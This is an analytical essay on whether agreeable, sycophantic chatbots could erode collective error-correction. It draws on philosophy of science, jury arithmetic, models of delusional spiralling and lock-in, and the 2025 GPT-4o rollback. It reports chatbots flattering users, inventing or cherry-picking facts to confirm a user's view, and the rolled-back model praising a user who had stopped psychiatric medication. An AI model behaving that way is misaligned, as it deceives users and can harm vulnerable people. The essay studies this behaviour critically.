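# Could agreeable AI weaken society's ability to correct its errors?

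## How societies correct errors, and how agreeable AI might interfere

Collective error-correction is the process by which a society notices that a widely held belief is wrong and replaces it. Much of this happens through institutions of disagreement, arrangements that make people criticise one another's claims. In peer review, for example, researchers look for faults in a paper before a scientific journal publishes it. Journalism and public deliberation provide a similar check on claims about public life.

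OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 500 million weekly users by April 2025, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking. Decades of agreement might weaken the habits and institutions that find mistakes through disagreement. Or chatbots might strengthen them, by informing people and checking claims on a scale that human critics cannot match. ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so nobody has followed chatbot users for decades. An answer therefore has to start from why disagreement corrects errors.

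### Why critics find what authors miss

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that human opinion is on the whole reasonable, even though few people can judge any difficult matter, because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. He thought experience alone was not enough, because people usually have to argue about what the facts show. He concluded that we are justified in acting on an opinion when others have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed. Someone who has never heard the other side has no grounds for preferring their own opinion, even if it happens to be true.

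Mill added that people must hear objections from those who believe them and "defend them in earnest", a condition that bears on chatbots. Hearing the objections from their own teachers, in the teachers' wording and with refutations supplied, is not enough. He made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side and a student can learn the grounds of a theorem without meeting anyone who denies it.

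Mill had no experiments to draw on, but psychologists have since run many. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber use them to support a theory that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, to help people persuade others and decide whether to be persuaded themselves. If so, a person thinking alone should mostly collect support for what he already believes (confirmation bias), but should judge other people's arguments better than his own.

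Their most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle about four cards that each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show, say, A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to pick the ones you need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number could break the rule. Many people pick A and 4, looking for a card that fits. About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but in groups that discussed it, the figure reached 80%. Transcripts suggest that members didn't simply defer to whoever seemed cleverest, because most changed their minds only once someone had thoroughly convinced them. If one person in ten knows the answer, only about 41% of groups of five contain such a person at the start (1 − 0.9⁵), so many groups must have put the answer together from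 attempts that were each partly wrong. Unlike most public questions, though, the puzzle has a solution that everyone can see is right once somebody explains it.

Mercier and Sperber wrote in ProSocial World (2018) that people are "much better at evaluating the reasons of others than their own". Mercier and three colleagues had tested this in 2015. They asked people to write down arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, and later showed them one of their own arguments as if a stranger had written it. Among those who did not notice that the argument was their own, more than half rejected it. But about half the participants did notice, as Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Those people tended to be the better reasoners, so some of the effect may come from participants who were paying little attention.

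Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, objected to the theory itself. He allowed that reasoning may have begun as a way to argue, but said that humans now also use it to reflect privately and weigh consequences. This is a fair correction, and it means that people without critics are not helpless. But the case for criticism still holds, because it depends on people reasoning better together than alone, regardless of how reasoning evolved.

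Discussing a question with others helps only if they disagree. Mercier and Sperber report that when all members of a group already share an opinion, discussion tends to strengthen it, because each person adds reasons that nobody examines and everyone leaves with more reasons to hold it. When members disagree, discussion often brings their opinions closer together. A user and an assistant that always agrees look much like a group of two people who share an opinion.

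Individuals with these habits can still produce reliable knowledge under the right social arrangements. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientific objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists", in a passage of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that Idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) reproduces. In his account, a scientist's complete certainty about a theory does no harm, because it provokes rivals to attack the theory and they can repeat the experiments themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), Popper thought criticism serves to eliminate false theories, while Mill thought it also improves the ones people keep.

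The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, listed "organized skepticism" among four norms that science imposes on its members. He called it an institutional mandate as well as a methodological one, so doubting claims is part of a scientist's job. Merton saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He thought a more plausible explanation for the rarity of fraud in science was that fellow experts check scientists' work. Physicians and lawyers, by contrast, serve lay clients who cannot easily do this, which leaves more room for exploiting clients' credulity.

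Merton's picture was too optimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists repeat only some experiments and take many results on trust. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism stood for 12 years before it was debunked. Any harm from agreeable AI should be measured against this existing system, which already corrects errors slowly and misses some.

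Criticism can also be plentiful without being useful, as when a journal receives many more critical letters but acts on none of them. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino lists four conditions a community must meet before criticism changes anything. It must have recognised places to voice criticism. It must respond to that criticism, by answering it and sometimes by changing its views. Critics and the people they criticise must share public standards that either side can appeal to. Finally, intellectual authority must be spread evenly enough that objections are considered on their merits, a condition Longino calls "tempered equality".

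Longino, a philosopher of science, also pointed out that criticism within a community cannot expose an assumption that every member shares, because nobody there is in a position to question it. The assumption may even gain strength, because it appears to have survived a system that weeds out bad ideas. Her remedy is criticism from outside the community, which is not always available. If most of the world consulted the same few assistants, outside critics would be even harder to find.

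### A jury of 101, and what copying does to it

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century how a group can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, about 61 will vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer vote correctly, which is roughly two standard deviations below the mean, so it is right about 98% of the time. With 11 such voters, the majority would be right about 75% of the time.

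Now suppose that half the time all 101 voters copy a single adviser, who is also right 60% of the time. The majority's accuracy drops from 98% to about 79% (0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60%). Each voter is still right 60% of the time, but when they all copy the adviser they make the same mistakes, so their errors no longer cancel out.

A more accurate adviser repairs only part of the damage. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, but the majority's accuracy still falls from 98% to 94%. Each voter therefore has a good reason to consult the adviser, even though the group becomes less accurate as a result.

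Having about half the voters copy the adviser on every question does more harm than having all of them copy on half the questions. Suppose each voter tosses a coin on each question to decide whether to copy the adviser, who is right 60% of the time. When the adviser is wrong, only about 30 of the 101 voters are right, so the majority is almost certain to be wrong too. Overall, the group is right about 60% of the time, no better than the adviser alone. With these numbers, once more than a sixth of the voters copy the adviser, the majority is usually wrong when the adviser is.

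This failure is shared error, in which many people rely on the same source and adopt the same mistake. The calculation overstates how much an AI adviser would harm a real society, because real voters were never independent. They read the same newspapers and went to the same schools, so the starting point was always some way below 98%.

Entrenched disagreement is a different failure, in which each person grows surer of a different view and stops hearing objections. If every juror had a private adviser who confirmed whatever that juror already thought, the votes would stay independent and the majority would still be right 98% of the time. Entrenchment does little harm when most people lean the right way and a vote settles the matter, but it does great harm when most people start out wrong. If 101 people voted on the card puzzle, with one in ten knowing the answer, the majority would practically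 never get it right. Only argument could correct them, and entrenchment stops them from hearing it. Collective error-correction concerns beliefs that are both widespread and false, so the case where most people start out wrong is harder and matters more.

Fixing one of these failures can worsen the other. An assistant that gave everyone the same firm answer would not entrench rival opinions, but any mistake in that answer would reach everyone.

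### Sycophancy and its origin in training

AI researchers call a system sycophantic when it tends to agree with, flatter or validate a user beyond what the evidence warrants. Validation means telling users that their belief, plan or conduct is right, whether or not it is, so a chatbot that confirms a correct sum validates the user without being sycophantic. Dropping a correct answer because the user asked "are you sure?" is sycophantic. Personalisation means changing an answer according to who the user is or seems to be. It is often harmless, as when a child gets a simpler explanation than a chemist. But a sycophantic system that personalises its answers can give opposite answers to two people with opposite opinions, and so may entrench disagreement even if everyone uses the same program.

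The tendency comes largely from how developers train these systems. The program behind a chatbot, a large language model, first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers then refine it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One common signal comes from human raters, who choose the answer they like better from each pair. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions are used to score the chatbot's responses. Raters, like other people, tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, reported in 2023 that both the raters and the models trained on their judgements sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a truthful one.

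A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a model. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one in 55 comparisons out of 100. A standard preference model turns this into a score difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The usual kind of reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by *e* raised to the power 0.2/β, where β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a model that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing about 88% of the time. Real training includes other signals, some of which penalize false agreement, so how often deployed chatbots behave this way has to be measured.

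The best-known case is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including better use of the chatbot's memory of its users and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI came to believe that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Besides flattery, OpenAI listed "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among the new version's effects. In one exchange that users shared, the chatbot congratulated a person who reported having stopped prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring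 the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI had missed the problem despite a fairly elaborate review. Its automated tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease. This was a small failure of error-correction inside OpenAI. The company's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals" from the ones the company intended.

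The episode is good evidence that developers can produce sycophancy by accident while trying to please users. It is weaker evidence about the role of the thumbs-up signal, because OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that separated that signal from the other changes. The quick correction is only partly reassuring. Users noticed the change because it was sudden and sometimes absurd. If the same change had happened gradually over five years, they would have had no earlier version to compare it with. In its first note on the episode, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

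Merton's contrast between scientists and lawyers helps explain why the pressure keeps coming back. Scientists are judged by colleagues who know the subject, but a chatbot that learns from its users' approval is judged as a lawyer is, by clients, many of whom ask because they cannot evaluate the answer themselves.

### Five steps from agreement to lasting error

For sycophancy in a chat window to weaken a society's ability to correct itself, a chain of five things has to happen.

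1. Assistants validate their users.
2. Users grow surer of what they already think.
3. Users consult critics less.
4. Institutions of disagreement get less criticism, or weaker criticism.
5. Errors last longer.

Each step needs its own evidence. An audit of chatbots can establish the first step but not the third. An hour-long experiment may show that people become more certain, but not whom they talk to the following month. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole chain has only about a 33% chance.

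This sequence might also break at particular steps. Popper's scientist could be completely certain without doing damage as long as his rivals kept attacking his ideas, so the second step is harmless without the third. The third step doesn't automatically lead to the fourth either. A journal sends a paper to reviewers whether or not its author wants criticism, so an author who has heard only praise from a chatbot for a year will still get the reviews. Peer review protects less against error if the reviewers also rely on agreeable assistants. Shared error can bypass the second and third steps, because an assistant that flatters nobody can still give the same wrong answer to millions of people, including those whose job is to catch it.

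The opposing hypothesis is that AI improves collective error-correction, because assistants can give sound information, fact-checks and counterarguments to far more people than human critics could reach. Mill wished for "some contrivance" that would press the difficulties of a question on a learner as forcefully as a "dissentient champion" would, and a chatbot told to argue the other side could plausibly do this. If this hypothesis is right, criticism takes less effort and becomes more common, and people abandon false beliefs sooner than they used to.

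## Models of one user and one agreeable chatbot

In the second of the five steps, users grow surer of what they already think. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether this happens only to vain or careless users. They wanted to explain why some people come out of long chatbot conversations convinced of outlandish things. The user in their model has no vanity and weighs evidence without mistakes, following Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief.

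### How one round works

The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model, vaccines are safe, but neither the user nor the bot has that information. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70% of the time.
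2. The bot privately draws two new facts that bear on the question. Each fact points to the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one fact to the user.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round starts from there.

The bot has two strategies for the third step. The impartial strategy is to pick one of its two facts at random and report it accurately. The sycophantic strategy is to report whatever fact, true or made up, would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the bot uses the sycophantic strategy in a given round. If she voices the opposite opinion in the next round, a sycophantic reply will support that one, because the bot doesn't favor either answer.

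In the basic version, the user is naive, meaning she assumes the bot is always impartial. A fact is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the view it supports is true (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each fact multiplies her odds on that view by 1.5. One confirming fact moves a 50% belief to 60%, a second moves it to 69%, and facts on opposite sides cancel. To be 99% sure, she needs odds of 99 to 1, which takes 12 more facts on one side than on the other (1.5¹² is about 130, and 1.5¹¹ is about 86). Chandra and colleagues call a spiral "catastrophic" if she ever becomes 99% sure of the false answer. They chose this threshold to represent the point where someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination appointment.

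### Half the users end up certain of a falsehood

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates (π) from 0 to 1, with every user starting at 50%. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial bot. Under these settings, their rate should be below 1%, because the chance of ever getting 12 facts ahead on the wrong side is (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and kept rising until half the users spiralled at π = 1. A bot that always flatters gives the user no information about the world, so the user is as likely to end up sure of the false answer as of the true one. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, rebuilt the model with 50 rounds and got similar results, with 44.5% of users spiralling at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

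Some of this damage might come from false statements in general, whether or not they flatter. To test this, Chandra and colleagues simulated another bot that makes things up at the same rate but at random. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every rate above zero. At worst, its reports are as random as coin tosses, and a naive user who treats 100 coin tosses as evidence has about a 23% chance of becoming 99% sure of the false answer at some point. Sycophantic errors do more harm because they follow the user's belief. After a run of misleading facts, she voices the false view more often and so hears more support for it.

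How much of this applies to real chatbots depends on π. Chandra and colleagues put it at 50% to 70%, citing SycEval, a test of whether chatbots change their answers to mathematical and medical questions when challenged. That is probably much too high, because SycEval's overall rate also includes cases where the chatbot corrected a wrong answer, as *FIGS* (2026) points out. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) quotes SycEval's overall rate as 58.2%, but the rate of changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one as only 14.7%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that small details of wording in SycEval's templates can also change which model looks more sycophantic, although the models still gave way at every strength of challenge.

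Even 14.7% doesn't measure π directly, because giving up an answer under pressure is different from choosing which facts to report. But using a value near it for π changes the result a lot. The user's belief depends only on how many more facts favor one side than the other, and that lead changes by one each round, so the spiral rate can be calculated without a simulation. At π = 0.8 the rate is about 44%, close to what Konigsberg found. At π = 0.15 it is about 6%, however long the conversation runs, which is still several times the rate with an impartial bot.

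### A bot that states only truths

Even if chatbots stopped making things up, for example by looking up and citing sources, they could still mislead users by choosing which facts to report. Chandra and colleagues modelled a bot that has two real facts and must report one of them. When it is being sycophantic, it picks the one that suits the user. If the user voices the false view, an impartial bot gives her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot can do so unless both of its facts point to the truth, so it does so 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). The facts she hears are all true, but they support her mistake nearly twice as often as they contradict it.

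The restriction reduced spirals, but at π = 0.1 the rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline. It helps because the bot also selects facts that support the true view when the user voices it. She then hears support for that view 84% of the time, up from 60% with an impartial bot. At a belief of exactly 50%, selection for the true view and selection for the false view cancel out, and she hears the same mix of facts as from an impartial bot. If the bot always selects, the mix starts to favour the false view only once her belief in it passes about 71%. Starting from 50%, about 15% of users would end up in a catastrophic spiral, compared with half when the bot can invent facts.

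These users all begin undecided, but a collective error is a belief that most people already hold. Suppose instead that they start out 77% sure of the false answer, as they would be after seeing three misleading facts. With an impartial bot, under 3% would ever become 99% sure of it, and almost everyone would eventually learn the truth. With a bot that always selects facts but never invents them, about 57% would become 99% sure, and checking the bot's statements for accuracy would find no errors.

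### A user who knows the bot may flatter her

Chandra and colleagues also tested a second remedy, warning users. Their informed user knows the bot's two strategies but not how often it uses each. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and after each reply she updates both her estimate of π and her belief about vaccines. On average, she learns how sycophantic the bot is. If it flatters her often, she discounts what it reports and her belief stays near 50%; if it rarely does, she moves towards the truth.

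Catastrophic spirals became much rarer, but with a bot that could invent facts they stayed significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. They declined from 0.6 upwards, because a bot that agrees nearly every time is easier to recognise as sycophantic. Informed users spiralled more often with a truthful bot, which combines the two remedies, than with one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect. This is plausible, because a truthful bot has to disagree whenever both of its facts go against the user, which makes its bias less obvious.

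They compare this with a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor facing a rational judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. It therefore incriminates 60% of all defendants (30% + 3/7 × 70%), of whom exactly half are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but convicting is still the best she can do with the evidence she gets.

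The comparison is inexact because the prosecutor must disclose everything the investigation finds, while the selective bot holds a fact back. The same theory also shows that there is a limit to how far an informed person can be misled. The judge's beliefs must average 30%, so if she demanded 99% certainty, the prosecutor could get at most 30.3% of defendants convicted (0.30/0.99). Similarly, a user who starts at 50% and understands the bot's strategies has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer, averaged over the values of π she thought possible. In Konigsberg's shorter conversations, this chance stayed below 0.2% at every rate.

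The informed user is therefore vulnerable only in a narrow sense. The alarming figures are all for the naive user, who reasons ideally but is wrong about her source. Real users may fall in between. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. The model's informed user would have discounted the replies, so something outside the model must explain why the two men did not.

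### One source and nobody else to ask

The model's least realistic assumption is that the user learns about the question only from the bot, never from a doctor or a newspaper. She also treats all 100 replies as new evidence, although a real chatbot will often repeat itself. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. This is doubtful for the naive version, because an ordinary person who gets bored, discounts repetition or mentions the matter to a friend may well do better.

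If a user gets half her facts from impartial sources elsewhere, the effect is the same as halving π. In the worst case, the bot always flatters and is free to invent. If she then hears five impartial facts from other people for every reply from the bot, the effective π is one in six. At that rate or below, the evidence she hears leans towards the truth however sure she is of the false view. Consulting critics less, which is the third step, therefore does the same damage as switching to a more sycophantic bot. This assumes she gives a critic's facts as much weight as the bot's, and someone who is already 99% sure may not.

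Outside evidence also matters in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), which uses different mathematics. In this model, the bot's echoing and the user's liking for flattery push her belief towards an extreme, while her scepticism pulls it back. If the push is below a threshold, her scepticism wins. Above it, her belief can settle in either of two stable states, one of them false. Strong, genuine evidence can still dislodge the false belief, though this is harder when the bot cherry-picks true facts. The paper does not estimate the threshold from data, so it is unclear which side of it real users are on. The same team's later *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) models a population by adding neighbours and well-informed teachers.

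Konigsberg added one friend, who talks with the user for ten rounds after the bot has finished and takes her reports at face value. When the bot always flattered a naive user, the friend ended up 11.4 percentage points less confident of the truth than when the bot was impartial. For an informed user the gap was 9.8 points. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but hardly protects the people she talks to, and calls the effect contagion. That seems the wrong word in the informed case, because the friend doesn't catch a false belief. An informed user whose bot always flatters stays near 50%, so her reports point each way about equally often and her friend stays near 50% too. The friend does miss a chance to learn something, which is a loss for collective error-correction.

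*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence for the feedback loop in real conversations. It analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoes the user. The users had the stronger immediate influence, but the chatbots' influence lasted longer. The method detects only the order in which messages tend to occur, so a worsening illness could produce some of the same pattern. Since everyone in the sample had experienced delusions, the logs cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary users enter such a loop.

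### From one user to a society

These models make the second step more believable than intuition alone would. The user grows more certain only if they trust the bot too much and hear little from anyone else, but this can happen even when the user isn't gullible and the bot says nothing false.

The effect could also be hard to see from outside. Batista and Griffiths considered a bot that draws its examples from whatever hypothesis the user proposes. They proved that the average belief across many such users does not change, even as each user grows surer of the hypothesis she started with, so a poll that tracked only average opinion would miss the effect.

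Whether a society suffers depends on things these models leave out, such as votes, arguments, journals and newspapers. Suppose 101 undecided, naive users each talk privately to a bot with π = 0.8. About 44% become sure of the false answer, and if the rest learn the truth, a majority vote will be right about 89% of the time. That is worse than with impartial bots, but much better than the 50% expected before they talked to any bot. If the same people have to settle the question by argument, their prospects are poor, because moving someone from 99% confidence back to 50% takes 12 more facts against the belief than for it, and that person would have to be willing to listen. Journals and newspapers might also show people the facts they are missing.

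## Models of a whole society over many years

The bot that Chandra and colleagues modelled does not learn from the people it talks to, but real assistants do, because developers train new versions on people's writing and preferences. Over decades, a society and its AI could repeatedly learn from each other. No experiment has run that long, so the only evidence about effects over decades comes from mathematical models, whose conclusions depend heavily on a few assumptions.

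### Counting the same evidence twice

Lock-in is a state in which a belief has become dominant and contrary evidence no longer shifts it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how this could happen even without flattery. In the model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, every person takes a new measurement, which contains some random error, and also sees the AI's current estimate, which is based on what the group believed a moment earlier. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, so each person counts her own earlier evidence twice. The AI then learns from people's increased confidence and passes that on too.

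The outcome depends on how many people there are and how much they and the AI trust each other. In a group of N−1 people and one AI, the AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ1, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ2. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself, and 0.1 means counting the other's stated confidence at a tenth of its value. In each round trip, the AI collects a share λ1 of the confidence of N−1 people and returns a share λ2 of the total to each of them, which multiplies the recycled confidence by (N−1)λ1λ2. If (N−1)λ1λ2 > 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount at each step and soon have almost no influence. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group then has no chance of settling on the true value, but always settles on it if (N−1)λ1λ2 is 1 or less.

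With N = 101 and trust of 0.1 each way, the product is exactly 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The group still finds the truth but becomes overconfident on the way. If trust rises to 0.11 each way, the product is 1.21, so recycled confidence grows by 21% on each round trip and lock-in is certain.

Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but whether it is weak depends on how trust changes as the number of users grows. With a billion users and both trust values still at 0.1, the product would be 10 million. But an AI that learned the average opinion of its users would give each of them a weight of about 1/(N−1). The product would then equal λ2, people's trust in the AI, so lock-in would require them to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group gets larger.

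The theorem also counts any miss as false, however small, so a group that settles on a false value need not be far from the truth. In the example with trust of 0.11, the group locks in an average of 100 people's early measurements, which would typically miss the truth by only a few per cent of the error in one person's single measurement. The miss is this small because people's errors are independent in the model, as in Condorcet's jury. If most people instead began with the same mistake, the loop would preserve it even after better evidence arrived.

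To see how lock-in might look in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people. Another copy of the model played an authority that read all their opinions and sent back a summary. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for young people. On every topic, opinions started out varied and ended up bunched near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formal model doesn't explain these extremes. An authority that only averaged opinions would have drawn the group towards the middle, so the extremes probably come from how this language model summarises and responds. The simulated people received no new evidence, so the simulation did not test whether evidence could have moved them.

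### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for traces of the loop in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a site that mirrored ChatGPT. They extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

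On this measure, the diversity of what users wrote fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that diversity may rise when people discover more uses for a chatbot or divide their tasks between the two models.

The researchers put more weight on the site's switches to new model versions, since new versions have learned from more recent human text. The trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could examine, though for one the result depended on the measure. Among the most active 1% of users, all six variants of a stricter test showed lower diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

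These drops in diversity are weak evidence of lock-in, because a new version may also answer differently or attract different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred. A deeper problem with using diversity as a warning sign is that it falls when people abandon a false belief, just as it does when they all adopt one. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to track which answers spread on questions where the correct answer is known.

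### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a different danger, in which the AI's advice is accurate. Its model separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from personal knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms. Personal knowledge is worthless in the model without general knowledge, because symptoms mean little to a doctor who doesn't understand diseases.

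The same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A doctor who works through a puzzling case learns mostly about her patient, but she also adds a little to medical knowledge. Her addition is too small to improve her own later decisions, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. Economists call such an uncounted effect on other people an externality. Because of it, people put in less effort than would be best for everyone, even before AI arrives.

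The AI in this model gives each person sound advice about the personal part of a decision. People sensibly put less effort into learning, and their immediate decisions improve. But they also add less to the common stock of general knowledge, while changes in the world make old knowledge less useful. As the stock shrinks, personal knowledge becomes less valuable, which gives people even less reason to learn. In the extreme case, called knowledge collapse, general knowledge eventually disappears, which makes the AI's advice useless too.

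The AI here doesn't flatter or mislead anyone, so removing sycophancy would not help. If flattery made an assistant less useful, and its users knew to discount what it said, it would do less of this particular damage. The mechanism also skips the first two of the five steps. People stop finding things out, so they stop producing information that might have exposed someone else's error, but they don't become more confident in anything false.

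Whether knowledge can collapse completely depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, any society that starts with some general knowledge keeps some, although more accurate AI leaves it with less. If it is above 4, knowledge recovers from setbacks as long as it stays above a tipping point, but declines towards zero if it is below that point.

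The figure of 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain a small stock of knowledge with the effort people supply. Halving a small stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people supply falls only by half, so the stock grows back. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and the stock shrinks further. An elasticity above 4 is a strong assumption, because it means that a 10% cut in the reward for learning would make people cut their effort by more than a third. The threshold also depends on details of the model. For example, it doubles to 8 if the contribution to general knowledge grows only with the square root of effort.

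In the model, more accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the level of knowledge at which a healthy society settles. At some accuracy the two meet, and beyond it every society collapses, however much it knew at the start. Just before that point the healthy level is still well above zero, so the long-run outcome changes abruptly.

### The case for less accurate advice

Welfare in the model can therefore fall as AI improves. Making advice more accurate helps people a lot when it is poor but adds little to their decisions once it is good. The added accuracy still discourages learning, and each loss of general knowledge does more harm as the stock shrinks. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, long-run welfare has a single peak at a limited level of accuracy, which may be zero. Welfare eventually declines as accuracy rises, even when the elasticity is below 4 and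 there is no tipping point.

They propose that a regulator could add random noise to the AI's personal advice. If a society's knowledge has run low, the regulator would first block such advice until people had rebuilt their knowledge, then allow it again, up to the best level of accuracy. This works only if the society still knows enough to recover without AI. The calculation also counts only average welfare over an endless future, so it leaves out any harm to people who live through a temporary ban, however long it lasts.

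The best level of accuracy may also be close to the level that causes collapse. When people share general knowledge very widely, the best level approaches a fixed fraction of the collapse level, and in societies with a tipping point that fraction is always above 80%. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that the best policy keeps accuracy some distance below the collapse level, but a regulator who had never measured that level could easily exceed it.

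Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that any government could enforce such a limit, because no company wants to make its product worse while competitors improve theirs, and accuracy is hard to define well enough to inspect. They prefer the model's other remedy, which is to share and pool human knowledge better. This always raises welfare in the model and makes collapse less likely, and it doesn't require anyone to make useful advice worse. But the accuracy that a society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its capacity to pool knowledge, so in a very large society, doubling the tolerable accuracy requires squaring that capacity.

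### Could AI supply the missing knowledge itself?

Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge. Their main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures for biologists to use. AI might also help people contribute more, for instance by turning a doctor's difficult case into a publishable report. If AI doubled what each hour of effort added to shared knowledge, people could work 40% fewer hours and still add 20% more.

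This objection is strongest in mathematics, where a computer can often test whether a result is correct. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite an AI search that had found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) by 2022, and later AI systems that write proofs for a computer to check. In such fields, AI can try many possibilities and keep the ones that pass the test, so it can add to general knowledge without copying answers from people.

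So AI's contribution to general knowledge is clearly above zero, at least in mathematics. Only the basic version of the model assumes it is zero, which Kallel and El Louadi treat as the model's most vulnerable assumption. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. Knowledge then can't collapse completely, and how much survives depends on how much AI adds. Because the world keeps changing, there is a limit to how precisely anyone can know it. If AI's contribution each period equalled that limit, their equations would put knowledge at about 62% of the limit even if every human stopped learning. If AI contributed a tenth as much, the figure would be about 27%.

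Mathematics is also the easiest case for the objection, because a theorem doesn't go out of date and a computer can check a proof without observing the world. To find out whether a school reform works, or whether a new drug harms people over ten years, someone has to collect observations. AI can help analyse them, but nothing like a proof checker will confirm the answer. AI's discoveries in mathematics therefore refute any claim that it only recycles human knowledge, but the model's warning still applies to much of medicine, policy and public life. Even in the model's extension, more accurate personal advice leaves society with less general knowledge than it would otherwise have.

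### Effort, experts and earlier alarms

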